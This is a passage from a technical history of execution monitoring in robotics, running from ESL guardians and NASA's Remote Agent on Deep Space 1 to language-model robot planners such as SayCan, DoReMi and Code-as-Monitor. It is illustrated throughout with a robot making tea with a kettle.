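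The guardian checks the maintenance condition by monitoring the water level while the filling task runs. If the level gets too high, ESL stops the task and treats the result as a failure, which starts the cleanup procedure. The guardian can prevent an overflow that the success test would have missed if it responds quickly enough. The programmer has to work out how quickly it must respond, using the same calculation that CIRCA's planner would have made.

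When the main task ends, ESL stops its guardian. This makes sense for the water level, because a closed tap should not overfill the kettle. But if the tap drips after the robot has closed it, the guardian is no longer running to detect the drip. The cleanup procedure doesn't run either, because it runs only when the task fails.

The heater poses a different problem because it becomes dangerous only after the task of switching it on has succeeded. It is better to put the guardian around a larger task, such as making tea, which ends only after the kettle has boiled and the heater is off. The robot would then have to treat that task as unfinished while it was out of the kitchen. Common Lisp, the language underneath ESL, has a construct for running a cleanup procedure after success as well as failure, but if the programmer used it to switch the heater off at the end of the switching-on task,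 the water would never boil.

Monitoring the heater within a larger task works because the danger has a definite end. But a worn tap may start to drip an hour after the tea is made, when no task is running. The monitor for drips therefore has to be attached to the kitchen rather than to a task, and run whether or not the robot is using the tap.

### Shared monitoring on Deep Space 1

ESL had its most demanding trial in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA had launched in October 1998 to test new technologies. The spacecraft was under the control of Remote Agent, a program that the Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had developed. Remote Agent had a planner, a diagnosis program called Livingstone, and a sequencer called the executive, which was written in ESL. The spacecraft's existing flight software served as the skill layer.

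*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes a goal for the executive as a state that it must maintain for a specified time. If the goal is to keep a device on from noon to one o'clock and it goes off at half past twelve, the executive turns it back on. Maintenance conditions are thus the norm, with exceptions for effects that only have to become true once.

The executive enforced these conditions with property locks. A task that needed the camera on locked that property in a table. A small program called the daemon compared the table with a database of the spacecraft's current state. If a locked property was no longer true, the executive interrupted the tasks that depended on it and tried to restore the property. The locks also kept one task from turning the camera off while another was using it.

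A task releases its locks when it ends, so locks alone would have left the same gap as ESL's guardians. The planner closed part of that gap by scheduling states as well as actions for periods of time, with rules about which could come next. One rule required a period of engine thrust to be followed immediately by standby, which the executive treated as another state to achieve and maintain. A plan that started the engine therefore also had to include stopping it. A similar rule for the kettle, requiring a period with the heater off after heating, would prevent a planner from leaving out the errand's last action.

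Livingstone supplied much of the evidence. It received a copy of every command, predicted from a model what the sensors should read, and looked for the most likely explanation if they read something else. Suppose the executive commands the camera's power switch to turn off, and the switch's sensor still reads "on". If current is still flowing, the switch is probably stuck; if not, the sensor is probably wrong. The executive could thus confirm a command with evidence from outside the code that had sent it, which Firby's early handlers could not do.

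If Livingstone found a fault, Remote Agent responded in two stages:

1. The executive requested a repair from Livingstone, which used the same model to find the cheapest way back to an acceptable state. The repair might be to repeat the command, reset the device or switch to a spare. Meanwhile the original task stayed active, and the plan continued if the repair fitted into the time allowed for the task.
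2. If no repair worked, the executive discarded the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and asked the planner for a new plan that took the fault into account.

In the second stage, making a plan took 50 to 90 minutes on the spacecraft's computer, compared with at most tens of seconds in 3T. This delay was tolerable because the probe could coast safely in the meantime. A robot holding a kettle under a running tap can't wait safely unless its standby state includes closing the tap.

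Repairs could also break conditions that other tasks relied on. On Deep Space 1, the motors that aimed the engine and those that turned the solar panels shared one electronics board. Resetting the board might fix the engine, but it would also interrupt control of the panels. Livingstone therefore received a list of conditions that a repair had to preserve. An ESL recovery procedure includes such a list only if the programmer writes one.

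Livingstone might have detected the dripping tap. Its models included an unknown failure mode, so it could diagnose a component failure that nobody had foreseen. Water flowing through a closed valve would contradict the model. But the monitors that fed Livingstone sorted readings into broad ranges such as low, nominal and high, and a slow drip might count as no flow. Even if Livingstone detected the drip, it would not break a property lock unless some task required a dry socket.

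### Four simulated faults

The team could not rely on real faults occurring during the experiment, so it simulated them by sending Remote Agent false sensor readings. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) lists four simulated faults, including the following three. On 17 May the camera appeared to be stuck on. The executive could not turn it off, so the planner made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera was using. On 21 May an electronics unit stopped communicating, and Remote Agent reactivated it. Then a sensor failed, and Livingstone correctly diagnosed a fault in the sensor rather than in the device it was measuring.

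The last fault was a thruster that would not fire. Livingstone could use the error in the spacecraft's orientation to narrow the cause to one of two valves, but could not tell which. A diagnosis only has to be precise enough to choose the right response, and this one was, because switching to another control mode, which used different thrusters, would work in either case. The "no flow" signal on the kettle errand is less useful because the robot has to guess whether the handle slipped or the mains is dry before it can choose a response.

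JPL reported that the experiment met all its objectives. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) lists these as capabilities to demonstrate, such as replanning after a failure or maintaining a property despite one. Each required only one successful demonstration. The flight is therefore good evidence that the layers could share monitoring on a real spacecraft, but it gives no rate of missed faults. The simulated faults were also of kinds already included in the models.

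### The deadlock

A real fault occurred in the executive less than a day into the experiment. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, 18 May, the ion engine was still running when the plan required it to stop. The experiment team on the ground detected the problem, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), a reprint of a JPL status report. The executive had stopped issuing commands, while other parts of Remote Agent were still working.

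Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain the error in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. Two threads, parts of a program that run side by side, were exchanging signals. Before going to sleep, one thread checked a counter for new signals and found none. A signal arrived in the brief gap between the check and the start of the wait, so the thread went to sleep waiting for something that had already happened. The other thread was waiting for the sleeping thread to send the next signal, so both would have waited forever.

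None of Remote Agent's defences caught this fault. Livingstone checked the spacecraft's hardware, which was healthy. The executive kept track of deadlines, but it had itself stopped. JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* describes a last resort in which the software waits for help from Earth, but that also depended on the executive detecting the problem. The components sent regular "I'm still alive" messages too, which help detect a crash but not a program that is still running without making progress.

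The flight software had its own fault protection outside Remote Agent and could shut Remote Agent down with a single command. The team had set Remote Agent to respond to faults slightly sooner, so that the flight software would step in only if Remote Agent failed to fix something. But an engine running normally is not a fault, and this one was a problem only because it conflicted with the plan. To detect the conflict, a monitor needed the engine's state and the plan's schedule, and the people on the ground had both.

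Their telemetry showed that Remote Agent was running and had not abandoned the plan, which ruled out several explanations. They then sent low-level commands through the executive to gather more information, and stopped the experiment. By late afternoon they had found the cause. JPL's press release presents the episode as a success for Remote Agent, crediting it with supplying the clues and even a list of possible reasons for the error. That may be a fair account of the diagnosis, but Bernard and colleagues make clear that people had to notice the problem first.

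CIRCA's timing rule applies to this kind of supervision too. By JPL's count, the first run began at 11 a.m. on Monday and lasted 29 hours, so it ended about nine hours after the problem became apparent. The team could take that long because the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. A person who checked a kettle every few hours could not keep it from boiling dry, because that takes only minutes.

### Missed signals

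The error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. It occurred only if a signal arrived at exactly the wrong moment, which ordinary tests cannot control. Yet Havelund and colleagues had found the same kind of error two years earlier, in the daemon that checked the property locks. If a locked property broke just as the daemon was about to go to sleep, the daemon would miss the change and could stop checking the maintenance conditions it was responsible for.

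They found it with a model checker, a tool that examines every order in which a program's threads might run. Preparing a simplified model of the code took about twelve person-weeks, and the analysis took another week. They suggested making the check and the wait a single step that no other thread could interrupt. But the code that failed in flight was in another part of the executive. Programmers wrote that part after the analysis ended, and nobody had run the model checker on it. After the failure, a team at Ames found the error in a weekend without being told where it was, partly because it resembled the earlier one.

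The project did not send the corrected code to the spacecraft, because there was too little time to test it and the error was unlikely to recur in a short run. On Friday, Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario on the uncorrected code. This time, a message reporting a change in the ion engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent. Remote Agent's information about the engine was therefore wrong, but this did no harm. Bernard and colleagues write that resending the sensor values at regular intervals would have avoided the problem, but they had considered this beyond the scope of the experiment.

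Both in-flight problems came from software that relied on a signal arriving once. Such a monitor uses little computing time while nothing changes, but a single missed signal may leave it wrong indefinitely. CIRCA's repeated tests use more computing time, but if one test misses the water at the full mark, the next may detect it. If the robot has to tolerate one missed reading, the gap between useful tests may be 2P, so the timing rule becomes 2P + C < T. With four seconds to the overflow and two seconds to respond, the tests would have to be less than one second apart.

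Neither method helps if the computer running the tests has stopped. The best protection for the heater would be an automatic cut-off, which this old kettle lacks. A cut-off would work even if every layer of the robot's software were waiting for another.

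## Deciding which discrepancies matter, 1998–2021

A robot with many monitors receives more reports than it can act on. *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) illustrates the problem with robot football, where the software observes the game about ten times a second and must decide each time whether to continue with its plan. A robot that replans after every discrepancy may never reach the ball. If it checks only the listed effects of its actions, it keeps moving but misses anything unlisted, such as the dripping tap.

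In the thesis *Model-free execution monitoring in behavior-based mobile robotics*, Pettersson expects an execution monitoring system to detect failures and identify their causes. Fritz adds state evaluation, the step of deciding whether the plan is still good in the robot's current state. His 2005 survey found plenty of work on diagnosis but very little on this step.

The survey also sorts monitors by the information they use. An external monitor cannot access the internal state of the agent it observes, so it has to infer the agent's actions from their effects, although it may have the agent's plan. An expectation-based monitor, such as GRIPE, compares sensor readings with values derived from the plan. A model-based monitor first estimates the state of the world and then evaluates the plan in that state.

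### Testing the rest of the plan

In 1998, De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski proposed simulating the rest of the robot's program from the new situation. If the simulated run succeeds, the discrepancy is irrelevant; otherwise, the monitor searches for a short repair program to run first. As Fritz observes, this method treats every relevant discrepancy as harmful. If somebody has already filled the kettle and the program can still run to the end, the robot runs all of it, including the steps it no longer needs.

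Simulation also takes time while the robot is waiting. The alternative is to work out in advance what the rest of the plan requires, as PLANEX did with its kernels. Fritz identifies this as a case of regression, which calculates what must be true before an action for a given condition to be true after it. Regression also works for actions whose effects depend on the situation. If water enters the kettle only when the lid is open, regressing "the kettle is full" through the filling action gives

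kettle already full **or** lid open.

A kernel is a plain list of statements, so it can't express the "or". Working this out early requires memory to store the conditions for every step.

A plan can pass both tests and still be wrong. In Fritz's example, a doctor has told a woodcutter to rest whenever she is tired. The planner expects her to tire after three chops and schedules a rest then. If she is tired after two, she can still carry out every remaining action, but the third chop breaks the doctor's rule and she faints. The planner used the rule to build the plan but did not include it in the plan.

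Fritz and others had dealt with this in their football robots by writing the planner's assumptions into the plan. The woodcutter's plan would then include "not tired" before each chop, and she would discard the plan as soon as one of these assumptions proved false. The same method could catch the unattended heater. If the planner had a rule that the robot may leave the kitchen only when the heater is off, the plan would include "heater off" just before the robot leaves.

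### When another plan becomes better

A plan may still reach its goal after another plan has become better. To detect this, Fritz and McIlraith record why the planner preferred its plan to the alternatives.

Their planner uses A* search. It repeatedly extends the partial plan with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated cost to come, using an estimate that never exceeds the true cost. When the search ends, no unfinished alternative has a lower total than the chosen plan. Fritz and McIlraith save these alternatives, along with those that the planner rejected because an action was impossible. For each one, they use regression to express its preconditions and its total in terms of facts the robot can check now. Before each action, their algorithm does the following:

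1. It lists the facts that differ between the expected and the observed state.
2. It checks whether the remaining plan still reaches the goal, and calls the planner if it doesn't.
3. It recalculates the plan's total if that total depends on a changed fact.
4. It does the same for the preconditions and totals of the alternatives.
5. If an alternative is now possible and has a lower total than the plan, it calls the planner. Otherwise, the robot carries out the next action.

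In their example, an agent has to buy goods at one of two markets and take them to a depot. Suppose driving costs 10 for the first market and 16 for the second, and each item costs 3 at the first and 2 at the second. For r items, the totals are 10 + 3r and 16 + 2r. An order of four is cheaper at the first market, at 22 against 24. If the order rises to eight, the second is cheaper, at 32 against 34, so the agent should replan. Neither formula includes the prices at a third market that the planner never considered, so the algorithm ignores changes in them.

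Fritz and McIlraith prove that whenever the algorithm continues, the plan is still optimal under the model. But the algorithm can also stop when the plan is still optimal, because an unfinished alternative may look better and then turn out to be a dead end or worse than estimated.

They tested the algorithm on standard planning problems, without a robot. In the shopping problems, they changed one fact at a time, for example by multiplying a number by between 0.5 and 1.5, which gave 2,574 cases:

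| Result of the check | Cases |
|---|---|
| plan still optimal | 1,785 |
| plan no longer reaches the goal | 105 |
| plan possibly no longer the best | 684 |

In 340 of the 684 doubtful cases, replanning showed that the old plan was still optimal. Only 449 of the changes, or about 17%, therefore called for a different plan. The check was on average 209 times as fast as planning from scratch and slower in only eight cases. These figures are good evidence that checking reasons takes less computation than replanning, but the 17% depends on how the researchers chose the changes, and the share might be very different in a kitchen.

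Like PLANEX, the algorithm would accept a false report of a full kettle and ignore the dripping tap. Ignoring the drip is correct if the only goal is to make tea, but someone who touches the wet socket could get a shock.

### What a check is worth

Even a relevant condition may not be worth checking. In *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2000), Boutilier weighs the effort of checking a precondition against the chance that the result would change the plan.

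Suppose the kettle's base is missing on one errand in twenty, and discovering this after filling the kettle wastes a minute. Looking for the base first saves three seconds on average, so it is worthwhile if the look takes two seconds. If the base is missing on only one errand in sixty, looking saves one second on average, and the robot should skip it. The loss from heating an empty kettle may be so large that checking for water before switching on the heater is worthwhile even if the kettle is empty only once in a thousand errands.

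Boutilier also allows for faulty sensors and for failed preconditions that may later hold again. For example, a traffic jam may clear before the traveller reaches it hours later. At each step, the system chooses which preconditions to check, then decides whether to continue or switch to the best alternative plan. Computing an exact solution takes too long for all but very short plans, but Fritz reports that Boutilier's approximations handled plans of hundreds of steps with little loss of quality.

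The method needs the probability of each failure and the error rates of the sensors, which are hard to estimate. It also needs a list of relevant conditions, which Fritz and McIlraith's method could supply.

### Explaining why an action failed

Sometimes the robot must work out the cause of a discrepancy before it can decide what to do about it. Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher built a system for this on a Pioneer 2, a small wheeled robot that carried items between offices. A supervising program for each action reported outcomes to the planner, such as success, stalled motors, a path blocked by an obstacle, or a path blocked by a door.

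The planner's description of an action separates normal preconditions from abnormal conditions. To deliver a book, the robot must be carrying it and be in the recipient's office. The planner checks these normal preconditions before it includes the action in a plan. It assumes by default that abnormal conditions are absent, such as the robot having lost the book, the recipient being impossible to find, or the robot having given the recipient the wrong item. When an action fails, the system searches the robot's history for abnormal conditions that would account for the failure and picks the most likely one according to the programmer's ranking. The programmer can add "inexplicable failure" at the bottom of the ranking. The system then corrects the world model and makes a new plan.

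In one test, the robot carried a book for Steffen and another for Sylvia. After Steffen took one, the robot found an obstacle in front of the door to Sylvia's room and took another route through the corridor. Sylvia then refused the remaining book. The robot couldn't sense what was in its tray, but its history was consistent with either the robot having lost Sylvia's book or Steffen having taken the wrong one. The mix-up ranked higher, so the robot took the remaining book back to Steffen, who did have Sylvia's.

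This goes further than retrying the failed action, because the mistake was in an earlier delivery that the robot had recorded as successful. But the robot began its diagnosis only because Sylvia objected. On the kettle errand, there would be no failed action to trigger a diagnosis.

Ranked explanations would also help when no water flows from the tap. The robot could first assume that its gripper had slipped and try again, concluding that the mains supply had failed only if the second attempt also failed. After the first failure, its history would still include a working tap. If a memory rule had deleted "the tap has water" at that point, the robot would have gone to the jug instead of retrying.

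The system time-stamps each observation of a door and discards it after a fixed period, about as long as the robot needs to travel to the far end of the hallway and back. In one test run, the robot could deliver a journal only because the system had discarded the observation that a door was closed; otherwise, the robot would have waited forever. The system also time-stamps abnormal conditions, such as an obstacle in front of a door, so a wrong diagnosis need not be permanent.

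Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher report that several runs went much like the examples, but give no success rates. They concede that the rankings involve "a great deal of speculation", and suggest testing competing explanations with further sensing. Fritz objects that the system has no state evaluation at all. It computes a new plan whenever it senses a door opening or closing, even if the robot isn't going to use that door. Thielscher and his co-authors recognise that this could become unmanageable in busy surroundings, but warn that a robot risks more failed actions if it puts off processing new observations. Fritz and McIlraith's test offers a compromise, since it checks every change but seldom has to call the planner.

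### Expectations from general knowledge

The methods described so far depend on conditions that a programmer or planner has linked to the task. Bouguerra, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2008) derive further expectations from general knowledge about the world and compare them with what the robot observes.

Suppose a robot drives to the kitchen, and its position estimate indicates that it has arrived. The action's only listed effect is that the robot is in the kitchen. But if the robot's knowledge base includes the fact that kitchens contain stoves, the robot can also expect to see a stove. If it sees a bed instead, it has evidence against its position estimate that comes from a source other than the navigation skill that reported success. The programmer doesn't have to add a stove check to the driving action, and the same knowledge would serve any other task that takes the robot to a kitchen.

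Bouguerra and his co-authors built two versions of their execution monitor. The first uses LOOM, a standard system for storing and reasoning with knowledge, and assumes that actions have definite effects and sensors are reliable. Under those assumptions, a room without a stove can't be a kitchen. The second allows for uncertainty about actions, sensors and the state of the world.

An illustrative calculation shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose the robot is 80% confident that it is in the kitchen. It detects the stove on 90% of its looks around a kitchen, and mistakes something else for a stove in 5% of other rooms. If it looks around and detects no stove, the probability that it is in the kitchen becomes

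(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 30%.

The robot should now doubt its position, but it shouldn't yet conclude that it is in the wrong room. A second look from another angle would help more than one from the same angle, because whatever hid the stove the first time may still be in the way.

Bouguerra and colleagues tested both versions in simulation and on real robots. Their approach could also provide two of the checks that the kettle errand lacks. The robot could use the general fact that a container gets heavier as it fills to predict a heavier kettle after filling it, and so detect the slipped handle. It could use the fact that closed taps don't release water to predict a dry spout after closing the tap, and so detect the drip even if nobody had listed drips as a hazard of making tea.

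General knowledge comes close to the "understanding" system that Firby had wanted, but it brings back the problem of too many discrepancies. A kitchen should also have a fridge, a sink and perhaps a table, and the robot can't investigate every missing item. Keeping only the expectations that affect the plan would solve that problem, but the robot would again ignore the drip. It therefore also needs to treat discrepancies as relevant when they involve harm to people or property, even if they don't affect the plan.

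### Planner and sequencer with a shared model

Evaluating a discrepancy often requires both the planner's knowledge of later steps and the sequencer's information about the current one. In 3T, the planner read the sequencer's memory between steps. CLEaR, a later system from JPL, coupled the planner and the sequencer more closely so that the robot could detect the need for a new plan earlier. On the kettle errand, low water pressure might make filling take three minutes instead of forty seconds. A sequencer without the schedule would keep filling until a time limit expired. With closer coupling, the planner could treat the slow flow as early evidence that the tea won't be ready before the guests leave.

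The two layers may also disagree because they use different models. A planner usually has a short description of what an action changes, while a sequencer has a procedure for carrying it out, with branches and retries. Suppose that in the planner's description, filling the kettle takes water from the tap, but the sequencer's procedure falls back on the jug. A later step that needs the water in the jug may then fail, even though both programs worked as intended.

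In *Planning Domain + Execution Semantics*, Konečný, Stock and colleagues propose an execution model separate from the planner's abstract model. It is meant to detect failures early by using knowledge about causes, timing and categories that the planner's model leaves out. This keeps planning simple, but programmers have to make sure that the two models agree.

The Refinement Acting Engine (RAE) removes the second model. Its planner simulates the same procedures that the robot will run and uses the results to advise RAE on which to choose. In the kettle example, the simulation would include the fallback to the jug, so the planner could predict the shortage. In simulated tasks, this advice made the robot more efficient and more robust than choosing procedures without looking ahead. Sharing a model prevents the planner and the sequencer from contradicting each other, but an error about the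 tap affects both, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

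## Language-model planners and the checking of each step, 2022–2026

The planners discussed so far relied on a programmer's descriptions of actions. In 2022, researchers at Google tried planning without these descriptions by using a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Such a model can list sensible steps for making tea even if nobody has written down the preconditions and effects of filling a kettle. But without a list of effects, the robot has nothing to compare with the world after each step, so its designers needed another way to check whether the step had worked.

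### SayCan

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe SayCan, which controlled a wheeled robot with one arm in an office kitchen and in a mock-up of it. Each of the robot's learned skills had a short description, such as "pick up the sponge". SayCan chose among them as follows:

1. The language model gives the probability that each description is the next step in a text that begins with the user's request.
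2. A value function, which the robot learned by trial and error in simulation, estimates from the current camera image how likely each skill is to succeed.
3. SayCan multiplies the two numbers for each skill and runs the skill with the highest product.
4. It adds that skill's description to the prompt, the text that the language model continues, and starts again. It stops when the highest-scoring step is "done".

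The value function checks preconditions, much as the context of a RAP method does, but uses a fresh image instead of memory. Nothing in the procedure checks effects. A skill ends when it selects the action "terminate", and SayCan then adds the skill's description to the prompt whether or not the skill worked. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the planner may lack the feedback it needs if a skill fails or the surroundings change.

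The robot may still correct the mistake using the next image. Suppose it fails to pick up a sponge, and the prompt now lists "pick up the sponge" as a finished step. The language model might give 5% to picking up the sponge again and 80% to bringing it to the user. The sponge is still on the counter, so the value functions might give 90% to picking it up and 10% to bringing it. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.045 for picking it up and 0.08 for bringing it, so the robot drives to the user with an empty gripper. If the value function for bringing the sponge had given 5%, that product would have been 0.04, and the robot would have tried the grasp again.

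The value function for placing a kettle on its base is as high for an empty kettle as for a full one, so it doesn't help the robot detect that the kettle is empty.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In the mock kitchen, it chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them and carried out 74%. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Three people watched each run and judged whether the robot had done what the user asked. They could see when a grasp failed, but the planner received none of their judgements.

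### Adding a success detector

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) kept SayCan's way of choosing skills and added a success detector, a model that uses sensor data to classify whether a step achieved its purpose. In the kitchen, this was an image classifier that ran after each skill and added its result to the prompt. In some runs, the prompt also included a list of the objects in view. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded. In the runs with disturbances, people deliberately made skills fail.

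| Tasks | SayCan | With success detector | With success detector and object list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Manipulation and driving | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Manipulation, disturbed | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Manipulation and driving, disturbed | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| **Total** | **30.8%** | **48.7%** | **60.4%** |

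The success detector helped most when skills failed often. Without disturbances, it made no difference in two of the three groups of tasks. Huang and colleagues report 120 evaluations for the whole experiment, so each percentage comes from a small number of runs. People supplied the object lists in the kitchen, so the last column overstates what the robot could have done by itself.

A success detector checks only the latest step. In one simulation, a robot had to stack all the blocks on a table and could knock over the tower while adding to it, undoing earlier steps. With an object list alone, the robot succeeded in 4% of runs. Reporting whether the last action had worked raised this to 10%, and reporting which parts of the goal were currently true raised it to 26%. On a real table, where an arm stacked blocks and sorted fruit from bottles, the success rate was 40% with success detection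 alone, 45% with an updated object list alone, and 90% with both.

The robot repeats a step needlessly if the detector misses a success. If the detector reports a success that didn't happen, the planner continues from a false record.

### The prompt as a memory

SayCan adds a skill to its list of finished steps, and so records that it worked, simply because the skill ran. Firby's original handlers updated RAP memory in a similar way, but RAPs also had a success test to evaluate against that memory, and SayCan has none.

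Inner Monologue's classifier provides evidence from outside the skill, but its result can still go out of date. Firby's memory rules could delete an old entry, but a prompt that only grows keeps the old line along with its correction, so the planner has to give the later line more weight. Huang and colleagues found that the planner sometimes ignored feedback altogether and proposed skills for objects that weren't there. A RAP interpreter can't disregard a true entry in its memory, although the memory may also contain false ones.

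The language model has an advantage when no prepared method fits. In one run, a user asked the robot to put any two blocks in a bowl, and it failed to lift a purple block that the researchers had made too heavy. A person diagnosed the problem and told the planner, which then proposed finding a lighter block.

### Conditions that the planner writes

Inner Monologue checks only after a skill ends, so it can't interrupt a skill that is going wrong. *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has the language model write each step along with conditions that should hold during that step, such as "the robot is holding the box" when carrying a box to a table. While the skill runs, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, is asked every 0.2 seconds whether each condition holds. If any answer is no, the robot abandons the skill, and the language model chooses a new step with the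 violated condition in its prompt.

One of the simulated tasks shows when DoReMi's earlier check matters. A humanoid robot carried a box and had a 4% chance of dropping it each second. DoReMi succeeded in 94% of runs, and in 96% after extra training for its vision-language model. A version of Inner Monologue with perfect feedback at the end of each step also reached 96%, but took 61 seconds on average, compared with 37 for the retrained DoReMi. It took longer because the feedback came only after the robot had walked to the table, and the robot then had to go back for the box.

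In the other task, the robot had to avoid obstacles that appeared in its path. With the most obstacles, DoReMi succeeded in 90% of runs and Inner Monologue in only 40%, even with perfect feedback, because Inner Monologue received that feedback only at the end of a step, after the robot had already hit the obstacle.

DoReMi's vision-language model was its weak point in crowded scenes. In a simulated task of collecting food with frequent drops, DoReMi succeeded in 37% of runs. Training the model on 128 labelled images raised this to 91%. On the real humanoid, the same training raised success at collecting food from 20% to 90%.

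Frequent checks also create more opportunities for false alarms. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a skill that lasted ten seconds would face 50 checks per condition, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Successive images are similar, so real errors cluster and the figure would be lower. The robot could also wait for several failed checks in a row, but this takes time. If it requires k of them, CIRCA's timing rule becomes

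kP + C < T,

where P is the time between checks, C the time to respond, and T the time until the damage. On the kettle errand, T is four seconds and C is two. With checks every 0.2 seconds, the robot can wait for three failures, because 0.6 + 2 is well below 4. The real humanoid exchanged data with its models only once a second. At that rate, three failures would take too long, because 3 + 2 is more than 4.

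### Monitors as generated code

*Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) avoids repeatedly asking a large model the same question. At the start of each step, GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, lists the conditions that must hold during the step and those that must hold at its end. When the robot moves a pan of bread to a stove, it must grip the handle, keep the bread in the pan, and keep the pan level throughout the step. At the end, the pan must be above the stove. DoReMi's printed examples put both kinds of condition in one list, so the list for placing a block includes the block already being in place.

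A second model then marks the relevant parts of the scene as points, lines and surfaces, and GPT-4o writes a short program that uses their positions to test the conditions. For example, the program might measure the angle between the pan and the horizontal and report a failure if it exceeds 15 degrees. Until the next step, a tracking program updates the positions and the robot runs the code without calling GPT-4o again. Zhou and colleagues describe the checks as real-time but give no rate.

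Code-as-Monitor allows the robot to respond to a tilting teapot before the tea spills. In a simulated pouring task without disturbances, the skill policy succeeded in 20% of runs on its own and 50% with Code-as-Monitor. With Zhou and colleagues' version of DoReMi it succeeded in none, because the vision-language model misjudged the teapot's angle, which shows that a poor monitor can be worse than no monitor. In a stacking task where the suction cup often dropped blocks, the success rate was 88% with Code-as-Monitor, 77% with DoReMi and 75% with Inner Monologue.

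The comparison somewhat favours Code-as-Monitor because, for the simulations, Zhou and colleagues trained their marking model on 100 examples from each simulator, while their version of DoReMi used GPT-4o without further training. DoReMi's own tests had shown that a little training can help considerably.

Another set of results needs more caution. On simulated tasks such as opening a drawer and turning a tap, Zhou and colleagues discarded every run that the monitor flagged and started another, so their success rate of 97%, compared with 91% without a monitor, excludes the flagged runs. The figures for DoReMi are exactly 3.3 points below those of the unmonitored policy on all six tasks, which would be unlikely if the researchers had measured each one separately.

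In tests on a real arm, people moved objects while the robot reached for them, or took them out of its hand. The original policy never recovered. DoReMi succeeded in 60% to 87% of runs, depending on the object type and disturbance, and Code-as-Monitor succeeded in 90% to 97%.

Code-as-Monitor can detect only what shows up in the positions of objects. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it does not detect the flowing water or the sound from a partly closed faucet, an example very close to the dripping tap. It also handles forces poorly, for example when a gripper pulls on a drawer in the wrong direction and nothing moves.

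### When the step ends

Neither system automatically keeps checking a condition after its step ends. DoReMi checks only the conditions that the language model wrote for the current step. In one example from the paper, the robot puts a red block on a brown one and then picks up a green block. The planner lists "the red block is on the brown block" again for the new step, so the check continues. If the planner omitted that condition, the red block could fall without an alarm. Code-as-Monitor likewise writes a new program for each step. The checks are therefore like ESL's guardians, which stop when their task does, although the planner can restart the checks.

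Listing old conditions again can make the robot repeat finished steps. This happened in Zhou and colleagues' stacking test, where DoReMi's detector sometimes wrongly reported that the green block had fallen off the red one. In DoReMi's own example, the detector reports that the red block is no longer on the brown one, but the planner's next step again lists the condition that the red block is on the brown one. This may be a misprint, but under the published procedure the robot would have to abandon that step at once.

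On the kettle errand, the planner could write the condition "the heater is off or somebody is in the kitchen" for every step after the robot switches the heater on. But DoReMi stops when the planner chooses "done", which it may do just after the heater is switched on. A safer design would keep each condition in force until the planner explicitly cancelled it. An omission by the planner would then leave an unnecessary check running instead of removing a necessary one.

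### A reasoning model above a learned skill

DoReMi and Code-as-Monitor both added monitoring to existing skill policies. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) instead describes two models designed to work together. The upper model, the orchestrator, breaks a task into steps, calls tools such as web search, and decides when to start the next step. The lower one is a vision-language-action model, a learned skill policy that maps camera images and an instruction to robot motion. The orchestrator does the planner's job and much of the sequencer's.

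If the user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator might look up the weather and send the action model the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model breaks this into movements of a few seconds, such as picking up the jacket. The orchestrator uses camera images to check whether the jacket is packed, while the action model itself determines when to start the next short movement, without a separate completion detector.

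| System | What marks a step as complete | Evidence | Checks during the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | the skill's own "terminate" action | the skill's camera images | none |
| Inner Monologue, in the kitchen | a success detector, after the skill ends | camera images | none |
| DoReMi | the skill ends with no violated condition | yes-or-no answers about images | every 0.2 seconds |
| Code-as-Monitor | the generated program | tracked positions of objects | while the step runs |
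| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | the orchestrator | camera images from one or more views | whether the step is complete |

The orchestrator's judgement comes from a different model than the one that moves the arm, which protects against some false reports. But both models derive from Google's Gemini, so they may misread an image in the same way. More cameras help when one view is not enough, as in one of the team's examples, where no single camera showed whether a packet of biscuits was next to a blue bowl.

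Speed matters as well. The team tested success detection on recorded robot runs by giving each model five images a second and treating its latest answer as current, even if the image it was based on was old. Many models took so long that their answers were out of date. If a model takes two seconds to answer, a tap running at 100 millilitres a second adds another 200 millilitres before the answer arrives.

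The team classified failures by cause on eight long tasks, such as sorting trash and packing a suitcase. In total, 22% of attempts failed, 9% because of wrong plans, 9% because of failed actions, and 4% because a step ended too early or too late. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, as the orchestrator, 44.5% failed, and wrong plans caused more than half of those failures.

Success detection was the smallest of the three problems. But the categories cover only failures within a step, so they would exclude a heater left unattended after the robot had correctly switched it on.

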